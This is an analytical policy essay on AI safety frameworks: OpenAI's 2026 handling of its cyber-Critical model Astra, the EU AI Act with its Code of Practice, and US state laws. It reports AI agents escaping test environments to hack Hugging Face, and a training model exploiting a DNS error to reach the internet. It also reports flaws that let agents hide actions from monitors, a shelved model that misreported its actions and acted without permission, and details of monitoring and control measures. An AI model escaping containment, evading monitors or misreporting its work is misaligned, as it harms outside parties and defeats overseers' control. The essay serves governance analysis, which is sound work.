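Conditional safety promises spread through the industry in May 2024, when sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Four more companies joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds beyond which severe risks would be intolerable and explain how the company would stay below them. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the model's risks below those thresholds.

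The Seoul commitments set a deadline for publishing safety policies but no penalty for missing it. METR's first comparison of these policies covered only three companies, all of which had set conditions for halting development and deployment. In December 2025, METR counted twelve companies with published policies, so eight of the twenty signatories still had none ten months after the deadline. Three of the twelve had no capability thresholds, but they had not necessarily violated the commitments, which also allowed other kinds of thresholds, such as estimates of risk.

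OpenAI published its first framework in December 2023 and replaced it in April 2025. In September 2026 it declared that a model called Astra had crossed the highest threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI's record is therefore a rare test of a duty to have safeguards running while a model is still in development.

### What High and Critical require

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three abilities: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. It addresses severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model reaches the High threshold if it makes an existing route to such harm significantly more dangerous, and the Critical threshold if it opens a new route with no ready precedent. The table lists the cyber thresholds and their duties.

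| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| What the model can do | Automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate the discovery and use of flaws that matter in practice | Find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a broad goal |
| Duty before release | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | The same |
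| Duty during development | Security controls, plus safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use | Safeguards against severe harm, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model |

OpenAI gave examples of safeguards for High models but none for Critical ones. It committed to halting further development of a Critical model until it had specified a Critical standard, and it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. On paper this was stronger than Anthropic's promise to define ASL-4 in time, because OpenAI would have to stop developing the model if it failed to write the standard.

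The weakness is that OpenAI decides both what counts as a standard and whether it has met that standard. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online critique of the 2025 text, objects that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because OpenAI did not say how sure it must be that its safeguards work. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and makes recommendations. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms, makes the final decision and can act without the group. A committee of the board can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

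The framework also has a competitor clause, which lets OpenAI lower its safeguards if a rival develops or releases a High or Critical system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must then announce the change, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and remain more protective than the rival. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause. Its conditions are considerably stricter than those in the second version of Anthropic's policy, and OpenAI did not invoke it in its three announcements about Astra in August and September 2026. In December the company said it had paused work that autumn without knowing whether other developers applied comparable standards, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Without that knowledge, a company would find it hard to confirm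 that a rival lacked comparable safeguards, as the clause requires.

### From High to Critical in seven months

In June 2025, as its models approached the High threshold in biology, OpenAI published the steps it was taking to strengthen their safeguards. In February 2026 it released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity, and it says it improved the cyber safeguards with each later launch. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that in July, AI agents OpenAI was testing broke out of a controlled environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services.

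Based on tests it ran afterwards, OpenAI believes the safeguards then on its products would have prevented the attack, but it was using them to control what customers did. According to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, monitoring was not running on the model that escaped because the company had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). Any capability threshold has this basic difficulty, because the duty starts only when somebody recognises the capability, and the developer may learn about it from the damage.

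On 6 August, after several days of tests, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It announced the finding the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI paused Astra work that did not meet stricter security rules, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and began monitoring all the model's work as an agent, including in training and tests. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) presents the slowdown as required by the framework, and Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests it may have been the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically over cyber concerns.

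OpenAI acted without waiting for proof that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. The framework calls for extra safeguards on models that have reached Critical or that OpenAI forecasts will reach it, so the duty began in the grey zone that Karnofsky describes. But Astra already had the abilities that worried its testers, and some work on it had been running under weaker controls until the day OpenAI acted.

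On 28 August, OpenAI restarted its largest reinforcement learning run, meant for future versions of Astra. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. On 1 September, OpenAI designated Astra as Critical and announced in the same post, *Path to Astra* (2026), that its safeguards were sufficient for release. It began the release two days later, at first limiting the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers.

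| Date in 2026 | Event | When the safeguard came |
|---|---|---|
| February | First model treated as High in cyber | With the release, for customers; monitoring of research work remained incomplete |
| July | Hugging Face incident | After the capability and after the harm |
| 7 August | OpenAI "cannot rule out" Critical for Astra | After the capability inside the company, before release |
| 28 August | Largest training run restarts | Before the future models that the run was meant to produce |
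| 1 September | Critical designation | Before release, with OpenAI judging its own safeguards |
| 3 September | Limited release | Before wider access to advanced cyber abilities |

The evidence that Astra had crossed the threshold was strong. It scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 more recently disclosed serious flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. During that test, the model found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Working with experts, it also broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system, starting from an ordinary user's account.

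The evidence for the safeguards was less conclusive. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of forbidden requests in OpenAI's jailbreak tests, against 59 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The filters and account checks behind the model would have to catch the other 8.5 per cent. OpenAI also recreated the conditions of the July incident and planted tempting targets in the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual product safeguards, tried to reach them in 56 per cent of tests, while Astra never did. The difference is large, but Astra may have recognised the simulation as a test.

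### Whether OpenAI had to halt

The framework's clearest instruction was to halt further development until OpenAI had specified a Critical standard. OpenAI did not fully halt. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) reported that some Astra training and evaluations already met OpenAI's new security requirements, while a significant number of other workloads remained paused.

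OpenAI can defend this in two ways. The instruction to halt applies to models that are Critical, and until 1 September the company had said only that Astra might be. It could also argue that its new security rules were the missing standard, since the framework does not require it to publish one. On 1 September, OpenAI did say that its safeguards had to stop attackers from misusing Astra and stop Astra from causing harm on its own, but it didn't say what test result would have been too poor to permit release.

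The designation came at the same time as the finding that Astra was safe enough to release, so the instruction to halt never clearly applied. OpenAI may well have been right about the safeguards, but a developer that can wait until its safeguards are finished to declare that a model has reached a threshold has considerable control over whether its own rule ever stops it. The expected update to the framework had also not appeared by 1 September, when OpenAI's link to the Preparedness Framework still led to its April 2025 announcement.

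### What the safeguards cost

OpenAI disclosed more about its expenses and delays than companies usually do, though it gave no dollar figure. Straight after the July incident, it stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored limited code execution fairly quickly, then reviewed the workloads one by one, prioritizing safety research as it moved work to the new environments. It also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research".

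OpenAI monitors the model with automated detectors that inspect its internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word) and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging a concern. If the monitors find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they page staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

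All this adds roughly 20 per cent to the compute OpenAI uses for monitored inference, which means running the model under monitoring. Constantin's description of this as "a fifth of the machine" overstates it, because training also uses compute for other things. If a training run used half its compute for monitored inference, the extra compute would be about 10 per cent of the total. OpenAI says the figure varies a lot between workloads. The extra compute is needed continually and grows with the amount of monitored work, unlike the one-time loss from a pause.

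OpenAI warned that the safeguards would sometimes interrupt customers' legitimate work, including defensive security and long tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

OpenAI also slowed down while its closest rival did not. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) notes that days earlier Anthropic had insisted its own safety measures were strong enough for it to continue, and that both companies were preparing to go public. The episode is modest evidence against the claim that a leading developer cannot slow down alone. It shows that one can do so for weeks, far less than the years Karnofsky thought it might take to build security that can withstand state attackers.

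### The September stop and GPT-6.1 Astra

The new controls soon failed in one place. On 20 September a research model in training exploited a configuration error in DNS, the system that translates internet names into addresses, and gained limited access to the internet. It used this access to query a public chatbot. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

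The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI set teams of AI agents to attack its research environments during the pause. The agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them escape, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI said the teams had found no route that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors. It repaired the weaknesses, barred frontier training from the live internet and resumed work on 1 October. It also built a control that can stop a research workload's further output within 35 seconds of an order.

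OpenAI had announced tighter network isolation for risky research work in August, and it had restarted the large run because it considered its new requirements met. The September escape may have happened in a different environment, but it shows that the company was still learning what safe training required after it had begun certifying its training as safe. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, also found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. One of them could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitors. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had patched all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

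On 28 September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, the model it had planned to release next. thezvi quotes a *Wall Street Journal* interview in which Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was less honest than GPT-6 Astra about which actions it had taken. It was also more likely to push ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. OpenAI said the model was not among those affected by the training pause.

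That decision did not involve a new capability threshold. Astra had been OpenAI's best-behaved model in the company's own tests, but its successor behaved worse, so the evidence for one version's safeguards did not carry over to the next. OpenAI also gave up a product launch less than a month after the previous one. However, the decision is weaker evidence that a company will keep an expensive safety promise, because a model that misreports its work is also a poor product. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the decision as part of the "normal course" of business and said the model would not have been good for users.

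### Safety cases and the unfinished rewrite

On the same day, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed a different kind of duty, under which developers would have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would amount to a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable, as used in other dangerous industries. OpenAI called that an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be difficult to match the rigour of safety cases in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

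The guidelines described in The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* include tamper-proof records of what agents do, live monitoring that can pause a run automatically, and repeated attempts to break the sandboxes, the closed environments in which models train. Under the guidelines, developers should also track whether a model recognises tests and set levels of recognition that would block the run. They should hide the model's written reasoning from the automated graders so that training does not teach it to disguise its actions. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not use by staff or customers.

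thezvi notes that they call for approval from the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist. He would add the board and technical staff, since the other three belong to a single level of management. He would also count an attempted breach as an incident even where a safeguard stops it. He considers the list a large improvement, though he doubts that completing all of it would make a sufficient case for a much more intelligent system.

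Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI has an incentive to judge that a model falls just short of a threshold. Requiring a safety case for every frontier run would remove that reason to understate the model's abilities. However, if the managers who want the run to continue also decide whether the safety case is good enough, they could approve a weak one.

By 18 November, OpenAI had reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to staff use, and again before it could move to outside customers. OpenAI's determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group. The company said these requirements slow its releases.

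OpenAI has been slower to put the new practices into its main policy. On 18 August it pledged to "evolve" the Preparedness Framework to cover training as well as deployment, and in late September it was still working on a framework to codify its safety cases. No rewritten version could be found by early December. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May, is a separate document about legal compliance. The August plan would add duties, whereas Anthropic dropped its promise to pause before reaching the relevant threshold. But without a new text, outsiders can't tell which of the measures introduced since July OpenAI must continue and which it may drop.

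### Whether the threshold or the incident did the work

The summer's events could mean that the framework worked, because OpenAI's tests revealed a dangerous ability and the company restricted the model before the public could use it. They could also mean that a hack pushed OpenAI into security work it should have done earlier. OpenAI cites both the test results and the hack as causes, and they came within about a month of each other.

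OpenAI clearly adopted some measures because of the Critical threshold, since the Hugging Face incident alone does not explain why they applied to Astra or when they began. Astra took no part in the incident, yet OpenAI put it under its strictest security rules as soon as it could not rule out Critical capability. After July, OpenAI required its new monitoring for training and tests that involved tools, and on 7 August it extended this requirement to every use of Astra with tools. It also withheld Astra's advanced cyber abilities at release.

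The broader and more expensive changes resulted more from the incident than from the threshold. OpenAI says it paused training for two weeks after the hack to harden its infrastructure, and its work on isolation and network controls began in the same period. The 11-day stop in September also followed an escape and involved no new threshold.

The five months from February to July are the closest there is to a test of the threshold without an incident. OpenAI had declared High cyber capability, and tying safeguards to that level produced protections for customers that, if the company's later tests are right, were good enough to have prevented the July attack. But OpenAI did not apply them throughout its research. This was partly due to the framework, which at High required safeguards against a model's own misbehaviour only for large-scale internal deployment, and an evaluation does not obviously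 count as one.

The incentives also suggest that the incident was the main cause of the delay. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation for failing to follow its own published safety framework. Even if that covered every promise in the Preparedness Framework, *F* in the earlier calculation would have been tiny next to the revenue from an early release, so fines alone would not have made waiting more profitable. After July, carrying on as before risked another attack on outsiders, along with lawsuits and lost customers, shortly before an expected share offering. The legal risk was real, since by late September Florida's attorney general had asked a court to halt ChatGPT's development until it had guardrails approved by third parties. The threshold identified which model to restrict, but the hack had given OpenAI much stronger reasons to accept the delay.

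## The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

Anthropic and OpenAI wrote their own thresholds and could change them. In the European Union, developers of the most capable models have also had legal duties since August 2025. The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, states these duties in a few broad sentences, and a voluntary Code of Practice explains in much more detail how developers can meet them. The Act identifies the models it covers mainly by training compute, while under the Code each developer sets its own capability thresholds.

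### One model from planning to release

Suppose Alder, the invented developer with the nerve-agent filter, plans a general-purpose model to sell in the EU. Training will take 100 days and use 4 × 10^25 FLOP at a steady rate. Alder has signed the Code, so it has to follow the Code as well as the Act. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the Act's rules for these models through its AI Office.

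| Date in 2027 | Event or deadline | Where the duty comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 4 January | Alder approves the compute budget and so knows that the model will pass 10^25 FLOP | |
| 18 January | Last day to notify the Commission | Act |
| 15 February | Last day to approve a safety framework, if Alder notified the Commission on 18 January | Code |
| 1 March | Training starts, and Alder begins assessing the model's risks | Act, on the Commission's reading, and Code |
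| 26 March | Training passes 10^25 FLOP, and the legal presumption applies | Act |
| 1 September | Release, once Alder has finished a full assessment and found the risk acceptable; its report goes to the AI Office | Code |
| 22 September | Last day for the full report, if the AI Office allows Alder to send a shorter one first | Code |

The legal test in the European Commission's *Article 51* is whether a model has "high impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has them and classifies it as posing systemic risk. Systemic risk here means a risk that comes with very capable models and could spread widely enough to damage public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Commission can change the threshold without new legislation, but the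 text of July 2026 still had the original figure.

Alder has to notify the Commission before it starts training. The European Commission's *Article 52* sets the deadline at two weeks after the model meets the test or the developer learns that it will. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* reproduces the lawmakers' reasoning that training takes a lot of planning and developers allocate compute in advance.

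Alder may argue in its notification that this model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), Alder would have to base the argument on what the model can do. The classification stands unless Alder persuades the Commission. A company usually settles such doubts itself under its own policy, whereas here an outside body decides and the developer bears the burden of proof.

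A model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP can still be subject to these obligations. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) points out that a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in a single pass may take only 10^24 if the model can compute for longer on each answer. The European Commission can therefore designate smaller models, using criteria that it says include test results, the number of users and access to tools. A developer that disagrees can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

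Once the Act covers the model, Alder has the four duties listed in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*. It must test the model by state-of-the-art methods, including deliberate attempts to make it misbehave. It must assess and mitigate systemic risks from the model's development, release and use. It must also report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay and protect the model and the hardware that holds it against cyberattack. The article does not name specific safeguards or specify how bad a test result would have to be to rule out release.

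### What signatories of the Code accept

Independent experts wrote the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* for the Commission. Its Safety and Security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) applies only to models with systemic risk and expands the four duties into ten commitments.

Alder must first write a safety framework. It must approve the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before release, and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approving it. The framework divides each risk into tiers and outlines the safeguards Alder would need at each tier. Alder must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached.

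During training, Alder runs quick tests at points it has chosen and justified in the framework. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for an imaginary developer, suggests one test each time effective compute doubles. Before release, Alder does a full assessment, normally with independent outside evaluators. According to an encyclopedia article, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a developer is exempt from outside evaluation if its model is similarly safe to one that already complies with the Code, or if it cannot find a qualified evaluator.

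Alder then compares the risk with its tiers, adding a safety margin. The margin allows for capabilities the tests missed, later improvements in the model, and safeguards that attackers may get around.

Alder's Model Report must give its reasons for going ahead and the circumstances in which those reasons would no longer hold. The report also includes the test results, with at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and any available reports from outside evaluators. Alder should send it to the AI Office by the day of release. If the Office believes Alder is acting in good faith, Alder may send the full report up to 15 business days later, provided it promptly sends an interim report with its justification.

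The AI Office receives the report but does not have to approve it, so Alder can start selling the model on 1 September even if officials first read about it that day. The Code sets a precondition for release, but the developer itself certifies that the precondition has been met.

Signatories also accept fixed deadlines where the Act says only "without undue delay". They have two days to report that their model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. They must normally update the report on each of their most capable models every six months.

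The European Commission says that most of the relevant developers have signed the Code of Practice. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral among them. A company that does not sign still has the four duties and must show the Commission that it meets them by other adequate means.

The Code of Practice acknowledges that signing it does not prove compliance with the Act. Breaking the Code is not in itself grounds for a fine under Article 101 of the Act, but the European Commission must take a company's commitments under the Code into account when it sets the amount of a fine. A signatory's promises therefore carry more legal weight than a company's private policy but less than the Act.

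### Who decides whether the risk is acceptable

The developer sets the tiers, subject to a few conditions. For the main risks, which include weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks, the tiers must be measurable and based on capabilities, and at least one must describe capabilities the model does not yet have.

In an example from METR's template, a model reaches the cyber tier when it succeeds half the time at hacking challenges that take a typical human expert eight hours. The developer would need strong protection against theft of the weights before building such a model, and would have to check customers' identities before giving them access to its advanced hacking abilities. METR stresses that the Code does not prescribe these definitions and that developers may choose others.

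A developer that has signed the Code of Practice may not continue developing, using or releasing a model if it judges the risk unacceptable. It must first add safeguards, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, and repeat the assessment. The commitment makes no exception for what competitors do. The Act itself does not explicitly bar a developer from proceeding, so one that has not signed must mitigate the risk but need not stop at any stated point.

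The Code lets a signatory update its framework whenever appropriate, as long as it explains the change in a changelog and gives the AI Office the new version. Alder could therefore raise a tier in August and release the model in September. The AI Office would see the change and could question it, which is an improvement on a purely private policy, but the Code does not require Alder to wait for an answer. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, acknowledges that developers choose how much risk to accept, but it goes too far in arguing that having to choose in advance prevents them from adjusting their tolerance just before a release.

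How much the Code restricts a company depends heavily on what counts as "acceptable" risk, as Anthropic's record shows. Anthropic dropped its own promise to pause in February 2026, but in October it was still listed as a signatory to the Code, which bars it from proceeding when the risk is unacceptable. The two positions are compatible because in both cases Anthropic itself judges whether the risk is acceptable.

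The Code requires signatories to always have a tier in place beyond those their models have reached. This is one of its best protections against deferral. Anthropic once promised to define its next safety level before reaching it, but later withdrew the promise. Signatories must also describe the safeguards for the further tier, but only at a "high level", which leaves plenty of room for vagueness.

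### Whether the Act depends on capability at all

There is a good case that the AI Act is not an if-then rule. Its duties began on a set date and apply to every frontier developer, whereas an if-then commitment takes effect only once a model can do something dangerous. Developers have the same four duties for a model trained with just over 10^25 FLOP as for one trained with a hundred times as much compute.

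Under the EU AI Act, the legal test is a model's capability, and compute only creates a presumption that the model meets it. The test compares the model with the most advanced ones, regardless of whether it can do any particular harm. Even if all of today's models were harmless, the best of them would still have high-impact capabilities, and their developers would have to apply for an exemption.

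A better reply is that the duty to mitigate risk becomes more demanding as the risk grows. For example, a developer has to mitigate pathogen risk only if its model can help someone make a pathogen. The Code makes this explicit by requiring risk tiers with safeguards attached. The objection is therefore mostly right about the Act, but it does not account for the Code, which calls for each signatory to write if-then commitments within a permanent legal duty to manage risk.

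Together, the Act and the Code make some forms of deferral harder. Alder has to test its model and report on it whether or not the model is dangerous, so it can't put off that work by denying that the model has reached a capability threshold. It can still leave the safeguards vague, because neither text specifies how much protection is required.

### The calendar and the fines

The duties came into force on 2 August 2025 for new models, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) describes the year between as a grace period for developers to work with the AI Office. Models on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to answers published by the European Commission. This extra time probably matters little for leading models, because developers replace them so often.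 It matters more for older models whose weights anyone can download, since these can stay in use for years.

The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher. It must find that the developer acted intentionally or negligently, and the developer may respond to its preliminary findings before it imposes a fine. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

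We can compare such a fine with the cost of waiting, calculated earlier. Suppose a new model brings in a share *s* of a developer's yearly turnover *R*, and its safeguards need three more months. Waiting costs *sR*/4, and the maximum fine is 0.03*R*. Even if the Commission punished every breach, the fine would exceed the gain from early release only if *s* were below 12 per cent. If it punished one breach in five, the threshold would fall to 2.4 per cent. A flagship model is likely to bring in far more than that.

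These figures assume that the developer delays the model everywhere. If it makes a quarter of its sales in the EU and delays the model only there, waiting costs a quarter as much, but the fine is still based on worldwide turnover. The limits then rise to 48 per cent and 9.6 per cent. The fine therefore gives the developer a much stronger reason to delay a European launch than a global one. A developer could respond by selling the model elsewhere first, and people outside the EU would get it without the safeguards.

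The Commission can also require a developer to reduce a model's risks, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. These powers could cost a company more than a fine would, but like any power to act after release, they depend on officials noticing the breach quickly. The Model Report helps officials do this by giving them the developer's own test results at about the time of release.

### Enforcement since August 2026

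The AI Office prefers to start with what it calls technical compliance dialogues, in which staff and a developer discuss the developer's practices, and to use its formal powers if these talks are not enough. It began using those powers within weeks. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests for information to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August.

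Mondaq describes two groups of requests. One went to developers of some of the most advanced models and covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summaries of their training data and had not taken part in the informal talks. Arab48 links the figure of more than 30 to safety and security, but Mondaq's account is more specific, so the safety inquiry may have involved far fewer companies.

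On 11 September, after AI agents had attacked outside organisations, a Commission spokesman said it was "high time" for developers to get their models under control and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. According to Cornelißen (2026), *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, the Commission had not publicly raised a recall in connection with specific incidents before. In October, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests. The Commission was still reviewing companies' replies as of 11 October, and no fine for breaching the frontier-model duties had become public by early December.

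The incidents exposed a dispute about whether the Act applies to models still being tested. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that some legal experts think it covers only models on the market. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model partly supports this view, since it excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release. A Commission official said the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that they would apply if a model escaped its test environment and affected the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case.

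That position is hard to reconcile with the Commission's guidelines. In the passage METR quotes, the Commission says a model's lifecycle begins with its main training run and requires risk assessment throughout. Both could hold if a developer becomes responsible for the whole lifecycle once it releases the model. But a model that is never released might then escape the rules unless it caused harm outside the company. OpenAI's shelved GPT-6.1 Astra could be an example. However, the European Commission's *General FAQ* counts some internal use as placing a model on the market, for instance when the model is essential to a service the company sells.

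If the official's position holds, a model's escape into the outside world would trigger enforcement, even though the Act also requires developers to mitigate risks from development. That would do little to prevent an accident like the one in July, when a model that OpenAI was not monitoring escaped. The Code's signatories have accepted duties during development, but it is unclear whether the Commission would penalise them for neglecting those duties before release.

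In cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*, Virkkunen argues that a company should not market a system it calls very dangerous. The Code, by contrast, allows a developer to sell a model with very dangerous abilities if its safeguards make the remaining risk acceptable. OpenAI used this reasoning to justify releasing Astra two days after declaring it Critical.

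### How lawmakers postponed the high-risk duties

The AI Act has a separate set of rules for "high-risk" systems. These rules depend on what a system is used for, such as choosing job applicants or controlling a medical device, not on how capable the underlying model is. In July 2026 the EU postponed these rules in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The amendments were in force by 29 July, when Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) appeared, a few days before the first of the duties had been due to apply.

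| Rules | Original start | New start | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems in sensitive fields such as employment, education and migration | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| High-risk AI built into regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |
| Making AI-generated content detectable, for certain systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 | 4 months |
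| Frontier-model duties in Article 55 | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged | None |

The European Commission proposed the changes mainly because the technical standards were late. Companies would have had to comply with general legal requirements before anyone had finished the detailed specifications for meeting them. The Commission argued in its proposal that its consultations had revealed problems that could "jeopardise the effective entry into application" of key rules. It also expected the changes to lower companies' costs.

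The Commission had first proposed that the high-risk rules start after it confirmed that standards and other support were ready, with maximum delays of 16 and 12 months. Lawmakers instead fixed the dates at those maximums. This gave companies certainty and prevented slow work on the standards from postponing the duties further, but it also meant the public would not benefit from an earlier start if the standards were ready sooner.

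Civil society groups warned that the delay could substantially weaken AI governance at a pivotal time, according to Foxxe Labs' *EU's Digital Omnibus Threatens to Push AI Act Compliance Past August 2026*. The Act's structure gives them a strong argument. Frontier developers also lacked a European standard, but lawmakers had provided for a code of practice to serve until one was ready, and the frontier duties began on time. Lawmakers could have tried the same for high-risk systems, although guidance for every employer, school and border agency that uses AI would have been much harder to write than a code for a few AI companies. That difficulty justifies some delay, but it does not show that every high-risk duty had to wait 16 months.

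The delay may also have lasting effects. Under the original Act, most high-risk systems already on the market when the rules began had to comply only if someone later modified them significantly. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* reports that the amendments clarify this grace period. If the cut-off moves with the new start dates, companies in the sensitive fields have 16 more months to introduce systems that may never have to meet the requirements.

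While relaxing other rules, lawmakers gave older systems four months to make their output detectable, instead of the six the Commission had suggested. They also banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The bans took effect on schedule on 2 December 2026, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, as The Brussels Times reports in *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

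The postponement rewarded the companies that had prepared least, although it was lawful and the missing standards were a real problem. Companies that were ready for August 2026 had paid for compliance more than a year early, while those that had gambled on a delay saved the money. Companies now have more reason to bet that the December 2027 deadline will also be postponed, especially if the standards fall behind again.

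## State laws and federal bills in the United States

Congress had passed no law on the safety of frontier models by autumn 2026, so the main binding rules in the United States come from three states. California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, New York the RAISE Act that December, and Illinois SB 315 in July 2026. All three laws require large developers to have and follow a safety framework. They are lighter than the European rules, which let the European Commission order a model off the market. California and New York gave no official a comparable power, and Illinois modelled its law on theirs.

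### Three statutes with one method

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger for a model | More than 10^26 operations in training | Same | Same |
| Trigger for the fullest duties | Developer's revenue above $500 million in the previous year | Same | Same |
| Main duties | Publish and follow a safety framework; publish a report with each new model; report serious incidents | Same, plus file a disclosure statement with the state | Adopt and follow a safety framework; report serious incidents; file a disclosure statement; commission audits |
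| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but 1 January 2028 for the framework and audits |
| Time to report a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Required auditor | None | None | An independent third party, every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York |

Compute and revenue determine only which companies have duties. The companies set the capability thresholds and safeguards themselves. Under *California SB 53* (AGORA, 2025), a large developer must have a framework describing the thresholds it uses to identify dangerous capabilities, the safeguards it applies when a model reaches them, and how it reviews both before releasing a model or using it extensively in-house. The framework must cover ten topics, including outside assessment and the security of unreleased weights.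 The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has a nearly identical list and also leaves the thresholds and safeguards to developers.

Both states define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

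In California, a developer must report losing control of a model only if somebody died or was hurt. The July attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so OpenAI would have had to report it only if it fitted another reportable category, such as a model deceiving its developer to defeat monitoring in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk.

Few models are covered so far. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites projections that the number of models trained with more than 10^26 operations will grow from a handful to about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The revenue test will leave smaller companies that train such models with only the lighter duties.

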